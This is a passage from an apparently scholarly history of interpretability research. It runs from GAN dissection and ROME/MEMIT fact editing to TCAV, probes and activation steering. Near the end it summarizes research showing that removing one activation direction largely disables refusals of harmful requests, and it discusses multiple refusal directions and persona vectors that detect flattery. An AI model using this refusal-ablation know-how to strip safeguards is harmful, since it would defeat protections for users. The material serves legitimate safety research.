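The MIT group, which worked mainly on image generators, tested its explanations by changing a network's behavior rather than by rebuilding part of the network, as had been done with the handwritten curve detectors. It first switched neurons off and on, and later rewrote weights. David Bau, who led much of this work, then helped apply the same formula to facts stored in GPT models. The formula carried over almost unchanged, but checking whether an edit had worked became much harder.

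### Switching neurons off and on

The generative adversarial network (GAN) was a common type of image generator in the late 2010s. In a GAN, one network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and a second network learns to tell generated pictures from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator so that its pictures are harder to tell from real photographs.

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generators that each produce one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. It first matched neurons to objects using the overlap score from *Network Dissection*. One neuron in a dining room generator matched tables of many colors, materials and shapes.

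To find out whether such neurons cause an object to appear, the team forced them to zero in one version of a picture. In another version it forced them to the average value they have where the object is present. The average causal effect of a set of neurons on an object is

δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

where s records whether the object is visible at a position, and the average runs over pictures and positions. Most objects depended on several neurons, so the team used gradient descent to search for the 20 neurons, out of 512 in a layer, with the largest joint effect.

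In conference rooms, switching off 20 neurons removed most people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The team guessed that some objects are so basic to a type of room, as chairs are to a conference room, that a generator can't leave them out.

Other neurons produced visible flaws. A person identified 20 of them in about ten minutes by looking at the pictures that activated each neuron most. Switching these off improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random neurons left it almost unchanged, at 43.17.

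The team also tried to add doors to pictures of churches by forcing 20 door neurons on at one position. A door appeared if the position was on a building, with a size, orientation and material that suited the building, but nothing appeared if it was in the sky or on a tree. The forced activations were identical, so something later in the generator must have caused the different results. The change affected later layers more near buildings than near trees or sky, but the team could not explain how the generator suppressed it.

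### A layer as a memory

According to *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022), failures like the missing doors led Bau to think that a generator learns rules about what belongs where, and to look for a way to change them. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau, Liu and colleagues treated each rule as an entry in a memory.

A layer multiplies an incoming vector k by its weight matrix W to produce v = Wk. This can be read as a lookup, in which the key k describes what is at a position, such as the top of a tower, and the value v describes what to draw there. The idea comes from papers that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson published in 1972. If the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, the matrix W = Σ v_i k_iᵀ stores every pair without error, because multiplying W by one key makes the terms for all the others zero. If the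 layer stores more keys than it has inputs, they cannot all be perpendicular, and the best W minimizes the total squared error.

Suppose training has produced that best W, and a user wants the key k* to return a new value v*. The new matrix W′ should do this exactly and otherwise fit the old pairs as well as it can:

minimize ‖V − W′K‖² subject to W′k* = v*

The columns of K and V hold the old keys and values. Without the constraint, the best matrix satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. With it, the method of Lagrange multipliers adds one term, giving W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ for some vector Λ. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

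W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Requiring that W′k* = v* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the difference between the value the user wants and the value the layer currently returns. C measures how common each key direction is among the old keys, so multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the change toward directions that are rare among those keys.

A case with two inputs shows the effect. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let C = diag(4, 1), so that the first direction is four times as common as the second. The key (1, 1) should return (1, 2) instead of (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), its product with k* is 1.25, and the gap is (0, 1), so Λ = (0, 0.8). The result is

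W′ = [[1, 0], [0.2, 1.8]]

The weight for the rare direction changes by 0.8 and the weight for the common one by 0.2. Changing both by 0.5 would also produce (1, 2), but it would add a squared error of 4 × 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.25 on the old keys, instead of 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.8. The rule reduces side effects but doesn't remove them, and it concentrates them on rare inputs. For example, the key (0, 1) now returns (0, 1.8).

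Layers in a real generator also contain nonlinear steps, so the team kept the direction C⁻¹k* and found Λ by gradient descent. A user made an edit by copying an object from one generated picture, pasting it into another and marking a few similar places. After someone pasted a hat onto one horse and marked several other horses' heads, the generator put hats on horses in many different poses, even though the training photographs contained no horses with hats.

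The team measured edits on 10,000 generated pictures. Replacing church domes with spires changed 92% of the dome pixels, compared with 41% for retraining all the weights on the same examples. The edit also altered the rest of the picture far less than retraining did. Replacing domes with trees changed only 49% of the dome pixels, compared with 10% for retraining.

Another test compared the rule with switching neurons off, on a generator of church images that had learned to imitate the watermarks on stock photographs. Of 1,000 pictures, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 had it at the bottom. Switching off 30 text neurons removed all the text in the middle but left text at the bottom of six pictures. Switching off 60 left text at the bottom of four and began to distort the churches. The rule removed all the visible text. Its example was one picture from which switching neurons off had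 removed the text. For this task, a direction that mixes many neurons was a better target than any set of individual neurons the team tried.

Bau and his coauthors ended their paper by suggesting that people would increasingly want to rewrite rules in other kinds of model, such as the language model GPT-3. The method was applied to image classifiers before language models. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) used the same update rule to make a classifier treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones, so that it could recognize a car that had them.

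### Causal tracing and the origin of activation patching

With an image generator, a user can point at a tower and the program can read the key from the corresponding location in the layer. A sentence doesn't show where the model retrieves a fact, so researchers needed another way to choose the layer and the token. They took one from earlier work on language.

The technique, now usually called activation patching, copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that language researchers were using causal interventions to check claims about neurons before the Circuits researchers began studying language models.

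Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used the idea to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The researchers then kept "nurse" in the text but set a single neuron or attention head to the value it has when the text says "man". The resulting change in the ratio is that component's indirect effect. The term comes from medical research on cause and effect, where a drug might act partly by causing headaches that lead patients to take aspirin. In GPT-2, a few components carried much of the gender effect.

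Geiger and colleagues, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), used swaps to test whether BERT follows a particular algorithm when deciding whether one sentence implies another. Since every pug is a dog, "this is a pug" implies "this is a dog", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction. The algorithm stores the relation between the two words and reverses it if the sentences contain a negation. If BERT stores this relation at a certain location, replacing the vector there with one from another example should flip BERT's answer exactly when the two examples' relations differ. The researchers made about 7 million such swaps at one location and found four groups of examples in which the swaps had the predicted results. The largest group had 98 examples, while by chance they would have expected almost no groups larger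 than 20. The result supports the algorithm only for those groups.

These swaps have an advantage over the interventions in *GAN Dissection*. Forcing a neuron to zero can put a network in a state that no ordinary input produces, while a copied activation at least comes from a real run.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues adapted the method to facts and called it causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored the model's internal state at one token and one layer to its value from the normal run. If this made "Seattle" likely again, the restored state must have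 carried information that mattered for the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle"), recovered 8.7 of those points. The team had expected to find important states just before the answer, but not this early in the sentence. Restoring the outputs of ten neighboring MLP layers at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring a single MLP output usually did almost nothing, so the experiment points to a range of layers and doesn't identify one layer as the place where a fact is stored.

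### The edit rule in GPT

Meng's team proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when processing the subject's last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they tried to write new facts into one such layer with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

ROME treats an MLP layer's second weight matrix as the memory. This matrix turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. ROME takes three steps to change the model's stored location for the Space Needle to Paris.

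1. The key k* is the list of all the layer's neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name.
2. The value v* is an output vector, found by gradient descent, that makes the model continue the prompt with "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. The rule from the image generators changes the matrix so that k* returns v*. The team estimated C from Wikipedia text.

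This matrix multiplication has no nonlinear steps, so the formula gives the answer directly, without the search that the generators needed. The method doesn't depend on what any single neuron means, because the key is the whole pattern of activations, so researchers on either side of the dispute over polysemantic neurons can accept the method.

The team built a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to insert. An edit succeeds on a prompt if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. It should also succeed when the prompt is reworded, and it should leave similar subjects alone, so that the model still places other Seattle buildings in Seattle. The table below combines these results with a later test of 10,000 edits.

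| Model and method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, one edit, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, one edit, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits, fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits, ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
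| GPT-J, 10,000 edits, MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new statement, inserted single facts just as reliably but damaged similar ones. Limiting how much the weights could change did more to protect the similar facts, but the edit then held for only 48.7% of reworded prompts.

Edited models also reflected the change when they wrote longer texts. After the team changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model described him as a colleague of physicians and the inventor of the first vaccine. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in his own field. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and judged ROME's more consistent with the inserted fact than those from restricted fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

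### Thousands of facts at once

ROME works on one fact at a time, and its performance began to fall at 32 edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, presented a version for large batches, called MEMIT. It spreads the change over several layers, six in the case of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Within each layer it adds

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

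to the weights, where K now holds the new keys and R holds the gaps between the values they should return and the ones they return now.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains how MEMIT relates to ROME. Both methods are designed to store new pairs while preserving old ones. ROME stores the new pair exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the total error across new and old pairs. In the example with two inputs, MEMIT would change the weights in the same direction as ROME but only 1.25/2.25, or 56%, as far. The key (1, 1) would return (1, 1.56) instead of (1, 2). In practice, a constant sets how much the old pairs count, and the changes in several layers add up.

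The softer requirement makes large batches possible, since meeting thousands of exact constraints could require large changes to the weights. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT still did well on all three measures, while ROME did no better than chance. Fine-tuning scored reasonably well, but the model it produced could no longer write normal text. MEMIT did nearly as well on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters.

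### Does tracing show where to edit?

Researchers edited middle MLP layers because of causal tracing results, and successful edits seemed to confirm that tracing had found where models store facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where the tracing effect for that fact is strongest.

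"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts editing success, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked.

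This result may partly reflect how little ROME's success varied, which left little for tracing to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase's team checked other measures, including reworded prompts and similar subjects, as well as other editing methods and a second model. It also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across the methods and variants, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most in a variant that imitated causal tracing by adding noise to the subject, a task with little practical use.

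The finding weakens the argument for ROME more than it weakens ROME itself. Meng and Bau had conjectured in the original paper that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, in which case the exact layer shouldn't matter much. They had also tested edits at each layer, and on average the edits that worked best were in the middle layers at the subject's last token, consistent with the average tracing results. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped identify this token, but they object to using tracing to choose a layer for a particular fact.

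They thank Meng and Bau for discussing the conclusions. Bau's group accepted the main point in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied ROME to Mamba, a non-transformer language model. The paper cites the result as a further reason to try edits across the layers instead of relying on patching.

Bau's team had already chosen layers in roughly this way when editing image generators. To reverse how windows affect reflections in a kitchen, they tried each layer and kept the one where the edit fitted best.

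Hase's team suggests that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so a strong change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing would then show where the information is during a normal run, while editing shows where someone can replace it. A successful edit at a location is therefore weak evidence that the model normally stores the fact there. This casts doubt on the practice of checking a location by intervening on it, which goes back to the vision work. Hase's team lists two of Bau's papers on images among the studies that did this. The objection applies less to the ski resort experiment, which removed neurons that the classifier was using, whereas ROME shows only that a new value can override the original.

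### Missed implications and accumulated damage

ROME and MEMIT change a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This is because the new value appears only when the layer receives the key for "Space Needle", and a prompt that mentions only Seattle doesn't produce that key before the model has to answer.

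A wider problem is whether the model also updates the facts that follow from an edit. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, and visitors from London no longer have to cross an ocean to see it. The procedure that chooses v* checks only that the model predicts "Paris", and CounterFact's main scores cover rewordings and similar subjects. High scores therefore don't show whether the model draws the right conclusions. Meng's team also warns that an edited model invents plausible details, such as Curie's vaccine.

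Repeated edits cause a different kind of damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-J many times in a row. With both methods, scores for similar subjects fell steadily as the edits accumulated, and the model lost facts from earlier edits. It lost almost three times as many of these facts with ROME as with MEMIT. A single edit was also more likely to disable the model abruptly with ROME.

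The small example shows how one edit can undo another. After the first edit, the key (0, 1) returns (0, 1.8). To restore its old value, (0, 1), the rule lowers the second weight from 1.8 to 1. But the key (1, 1) then returns (1, 1.2), so 80% of the first edit is gone. The rule didn't protect the first edit, because C describes the keys from before any editing.

A newer group of methods restricts changes more tightly. *CaseEdit* (2025) applies one of them, null-space constrained editing, to commonsense knowledge in small language models. This method changes weights only along directions that the keys to be preserved do not use. If C were diag(4, 0) in the example, the edit would change only the second direction, giving [[1, 0], [0, 2]], and every old key would return exactly what it did before. This works as long as the old keys leave some directions free and the sample of text used to estimate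 them misses nothing important. The method does not make a model draw conclusions from a new fact.

The original rule is still used for images too. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses it to correct unreliable behavior in image classifiers. Causal tracing has become one example of a broader approach. In their June 2026 survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, including Bau and Belinkov, proposed organizing all of interpretability around the analysis that Vig's team had introduced to language models. They complain that researchers often don't define which units they treat as causes, whether neurons, directions or whole layers. This matters because, as Hase's result shows, a layer can be a good place to intervene without being where a fact is normally stored.

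### Why images were easier to check

A bad edit to an image generator is easy to notice because anyone can see a distorted church. Researchers can also sample the generator's whole range by feeding it random numbers. Bau's team generated pictures from the same numbers before and after an edit, masked out the domes, and measured what else had changed. With a language model, testers have to think of the prompts themselves, and an edit that passes on thousands of prompts may still fail on one they didn't try.

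The goals also differed. An edited fact has to be consistent with many other facts, whereas an image of a tree growing out of a church tower doesn't have to match anything outside the picture, and its strangeness was part of the appeal.

The success of editing image generators probably made editing facts in language models look more promising than it was, but so did ROME's own scores. The MEMIT paper asked whether methods based on interpretability might become a common alternative to fine-tuning. The ROME paper more cautiously described its method as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not a practical way to update them.

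The image experiments had also given some reason to hope that an edit would carry its implications with it. When Bau's team switched on window neurons in a kitchen image generator, reflections appeared on shiny tables without further instructions. Users would want the same from edited facts, so that a language model edited to place something in Paris would also place it in France. But the reflections appeared only because the generator had learned a separate rule linking them to windows, from photographs that contained both. The team could reverse that rule with one edit while leaving the windows unchanged.

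## Concepts as directions, from TCAV to steering vectors

Methods like ROME change a network's weights. Researchers can also leave the weights alone and push the activations in a chosen direction while the network runs, for example toward love and away from hate. Vision researchers could find directions for concepts by 2017, but language researchers had been adding and subtracting word vectors since 2013. The work on language models drew on both.

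### How much stripes matter to a zebra

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Unlike Network Dissection, which started from a neuron and looked for its concept, TCAV starts with a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, and measures whether it affects the network's prediction of a class, such as zebra. TCAV has four steps.

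1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one test, 30 pictures of each concept were enough.
2. The program records one layer's activations on both sets and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.
3. For each zebra photograph x, the program computes S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. S(x) is positive if a small step toward stripes would raise the zebra score.
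4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If 90 out of 100 are positive, the score is 0.9.

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5, the value for a direction that raises the class score as often as it lowers it. In one layer of InceptionV1, "dotted" scored highly for zebras but failed this test. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes how others have compared a concept's score directly with the scores of random images.

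TCAV also found associations that nobody had put into the class labels. The concept "female" influenced predictions of the class "apron". In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a sign of more advanced disease counted toward the mild grade, and the network did often grade mild cases as moderate.

Repeating the procedure doesn't catch every false result, because all the runs use the same concept pictures. If every striped picture shows fabric, every run will find a mixture of stripes and fabric. The classifier can also mislead even when the pictures are good. Suppose stripes raise only neuron A, while A and neuron B share random variation unrelated to stripes. The best classifier subtracts B from A to cancel the variation, so v points along (1, −1). If B lowers the zebra score and A has no effect on it, a step along v raises the score for every photograph. TCAV then returns 1 in every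 run, although stripes don't affect the score.

### Net2Vec and arithmetic on faces

A concept activation vector usually combines many neurons. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much combining them helps. They used the Broden images from Network Dissection to learn a weight for every neuron in a layer, so that the weighted combination would recognize a given concept.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a weighted combination of neurons did at least as well as the best single neuron for 88.1% of concepts at detecting whether a picture contained the concept, and for 75.7% at marking where it appeared. Most of the exceptions had few training pictures or were very small objects. A single neuron is a combination with one nonzero weight, so combinations should do at least as well when there is enough data. The number of neurons that helped is more informative. Accuracy at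 detecting whether a concept was present leveled off at around 50 of the layer's 256 neurons for most kinds of concept, and at about 15 for scenes.

Net2Vec also found that a single neuron could help encode several concepts. One neuron was useful for sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responds to the torsos of grazing animals. So Net2Vec's result is not evidence of superposition, since "sheep" is a label that people chose, and a network could recognize sheep with several neurons that each have a clear meaning. The single-neuron view was also partly right, because neurons that matched a concept well by themselves tended to get large weights.

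Fong and Vedaldi also did arithmetic with their vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky", though with a cosine similarity of only 0.17. Image generators gave more striking examples. Alec Radford and colleagues took a GAN's random inputs, or latent vectors, for pictures of men with glasses, subtracted those for men without glasses and added those for women without glasses. The generator then drew women with glasses, as *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) recounts. Radford's paper, *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), reports that results were unstable with one example of each kind but consistent with an average of three. This arithmetic shows how the generator responds to its input but reveals little about its hidden layers.

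### Words, probes and control tasks

Radford's team took the idea from language research. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how enthusiasm cooled when critics pointed out that some properties of word vectors had no bearing on how well language software worked, and that word frequency strongly affected the vectors' geometry.

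TCAV's classifier is a linear probe, and language researchers also trained probes to predict properties such as a word's part of speech. Probes had a problem similar to the one with random pictures, because a powerful enough probe can learn almost anything from almost any activations.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe is just memorizing its task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network has no information about these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random tags, its selectivity would be only 7 points, and memorization could explain most of its success.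 In their tests, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepted the need for a baseline but objected to using control tasks. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy for a control task is therefore pure memorization, which makes the task unlike real language.

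### Adding a vector to a language model

Nishant Subramani and colleagues introduced steering vectors for language models in 2022. They used gradient descent to find a vector that made a model produce a particular sentence. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Alexander Turner, Lisa Thiergart and colleagues described a method that needed much less computation. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the residual stream activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt.

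The steered model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." The team chose each published example as the best of three attempts, but it also measured the effect. At the best layer, a vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2 XL's texts that mentioned them from about 2% to over 90%. Sentiment was harder to change. When Llama 3 continued negative film reviews, steering raised the share of positive continuations from 41.7% to 66.9% and made the text noticeably less fluent.

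Turner and colleagues regarded steering as stronger evidence for concept directions than probing, because the later layers respond to the added vector. They were right, but, as with model editing, the model may not normally use a vector that can change its output.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) turned such methods into a research program and presented it as an alternative to studying neurons and circuits. To find a direction for truth, they asked a model how truthful various statements were, recorded its activations, and computed the differences between the activations for pairs of statements. The direction was the main axis along which these differences varied. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough.

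Zou and colleagues tested the truth direction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest Llama 2 chat model chose the right answer 29.9% of the time under the standard scoring. Choosing the answer with the highest reading along the truth direction raised this to 69.8%. They concluded that the model often knowingly gave false answers. But the scoring method can explain much of the gap, since asking the model to rate how true each answer was gave 59.2%. The activations clearly contained information about which answers were true, but the result doesn't show that the model used that information and still chose to answer falsely.

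### What steering took from vision

Citations suggest that steering derives more from vector arithmetic than from TCAV. Turner and colleagues credit word2vec and work on image generators, including a direction that made faces smile, but do not cite TCAV. Zou and colleagues cite TCAV, Net2Vec and Network Dissection among many forerunners. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors to word analogies. Even Chatzoudis and colleagues, who brought steering back to vision with CLIP, credit Mikolov, Turner and Zou but not TCAV in their summary of earlier steering work.

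TCAV and inference-time intervention (2023) share two authors, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. Inference-time intervention uses linear probes to find attention heads whose activations distinguish true statements from false ones, then shifts those activations in the direction associated with true statements. Turner's team describes the method as similar to its own but developed independently.

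The basic operation of steering was thus used first on words, then in image generators, and then on language again. TCAV added a way for users to define any concept with a handful of examples and look for it in a hidden layer. Later steering work does the same, but language researchers could have gotten the idea from their own probes.

### Refusal and character traits

Most later work finds directions by taking a difference of means. The researcher collects activations from texts that show the concept and texts that don't, averages each group, and subtracts:

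v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Adding αv to an activation h strengthens the concept. To remove the concept, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along v, leaving h − (h · u)u, where u is v scaled to length 1.

In the example with neurons A and B, the difference of means is (1, 0), because the shared variation averages out. The classifier's vector, (1, −1), detects stripes better, but adding it to an activation also lowers B, which stripes never do.

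Andy Arditi and colleagues applied the method to refusals in chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Removing one direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. The finding was worrying for safety because it suggested that refusal training can leave a model with a single point of failure.

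Later studies found more than one direction involved in refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two from 2025. One found families of directions that control refusal, and the other separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing, so a model can recognize that a request is harmful and still comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing an unsafe request or one the model is unable to carry out. The directions differed, but steering along any of them had much the same effect, raising or lowering refusals of all kinds. Using sparse autoencoders, the paper attributes this similarity to a shared core of refusal features, with other features affecting the style of the refusal.

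In 2025 researchers working with Anthropic, including Arditi, extended the method to character traits. They prompted a model both to show a trait, such as flattery, and to avoid it, then took the difference between the mean activations in the two cases. They called the results persona vectors and used them to detect and counteract shifts in a model's character during training.

### How linear are the representations?

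All this work depends on the linear representation hypothesis. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) states it as the claim that high-level concepts are directions, or one-dimensional subspaces, in a model's activation space. According to *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), researchers have meant different things by this:

- Changing only the concept always shifts the vector the same way, as from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman".
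- A linear probe can read the concept from the activations.
- Adding the direction changes the concept in the output.

Kiho Park and colleagues connected these meanings in a formal definition, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates. A language model gives the next token y a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), where λ is the final vector for the text so far and γ(y) is a learned vector for the token. A direction v represents a yes-or-no concept m if, for any α > 0,

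P(m = 1 | λ + αv) > P(m = 1 | λ)

Park's definition also requires that adding v leave unrelated concepts unchanged. For example, adding a gender direction should change "king" to "queen" without also switching the language from English to French.

At the last layer, the architecture provides some of this linearity. The log odds of "queen" over "king" are λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), so adding αv to λ changes them by the same amount in every text. The hypothesis is a much stronger claim about the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

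*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims: that activations are sums of feature directions, and that a linear function can read the features back. The toy model that stores three features in two numbers fits the first claim but not the second, because it needs ReLU, which is nonlinear, to remove false readings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

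There is good evidence that many concepts have a useful direction. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites linear representations of place, time and truth. The stronger claim, that every feature is a single direction, is almost certainly false. Models represent days of the week on a circle and character counts on a curve, and they use these shapes. Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that some small recurrent networks store a sequence by giving the token at each position a different magnitude, which no set of fixed directions can describe. Vision researchers had raised a related objection to TCAV in 2022, arguing that examples of one concept may form several separate clusters.

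### AxBench

By 2025 researchers had many ways to find a concept's direction but no common test for comparing them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, a language model helped write 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

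In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't, some of which used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model responded to ordinary instructions while a method pushed it toward the concept. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that got 0 on any of them got 0 overall.

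| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
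| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs did worse than a simple difference of means at both detecting concepts and steering, and prompting worked better than every steering method. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came closest to prompting. The linear probe, which is essentially TCAV's vector, was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, much as one would expect from the two-neuron example.

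The detection results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. Using labeled examples to choose the feature raised the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor feature labels caused much of the failure. Counting words scored 0.914, which suggests that many of the concepts were close to keywords. The steering results are stronger evidence, because choosing a feature that was better at detection didn't improve steering.

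Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, responded with a defense of SAEs. They labeled features with topic tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They also set the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

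The reply addresses a different question, because AxBench tests whether a method can produce a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen look for concepts that the SAE represents well. The comparison with LoRA also favors the SAE, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored better on the new, simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. Still, the study shows that good steering features exist and that the published labels had hidden them. Jørgensen and Hansen see steering as a way to check what a feature means, but they call it "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products.

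### What became of the random-concept test

TCAV's users had to show that their concept did better than chance. Steering studies more often compare a vector with the unsteered model or with other methods, as Turner's team does in its main experiments. AxBench's results don't include a random direction either. The lack of a random comparison matters more for refusal or honesty, because adding any large vector can disrupt a model enough to change how often it refuses. It matters little for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, which a random vector is unlikely to bring up. Researchers need to test random vectors of the same length to tell a specific effect from general damage. Zou and colleagues recommend comparing with a baseline condition but don't say that it should be random. Jørgensen and Hansen come closer to TCAV's test by comparing their selected features with 100 random ones.

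Random controls have lasted better in probing, where researchers still use Hewitt and Liang's version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to probes that predict whether an activation copied from a step-by-step solution will help a model answer directly. Activations from early in the solution help more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

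## Tests that vision research had already learned to demand

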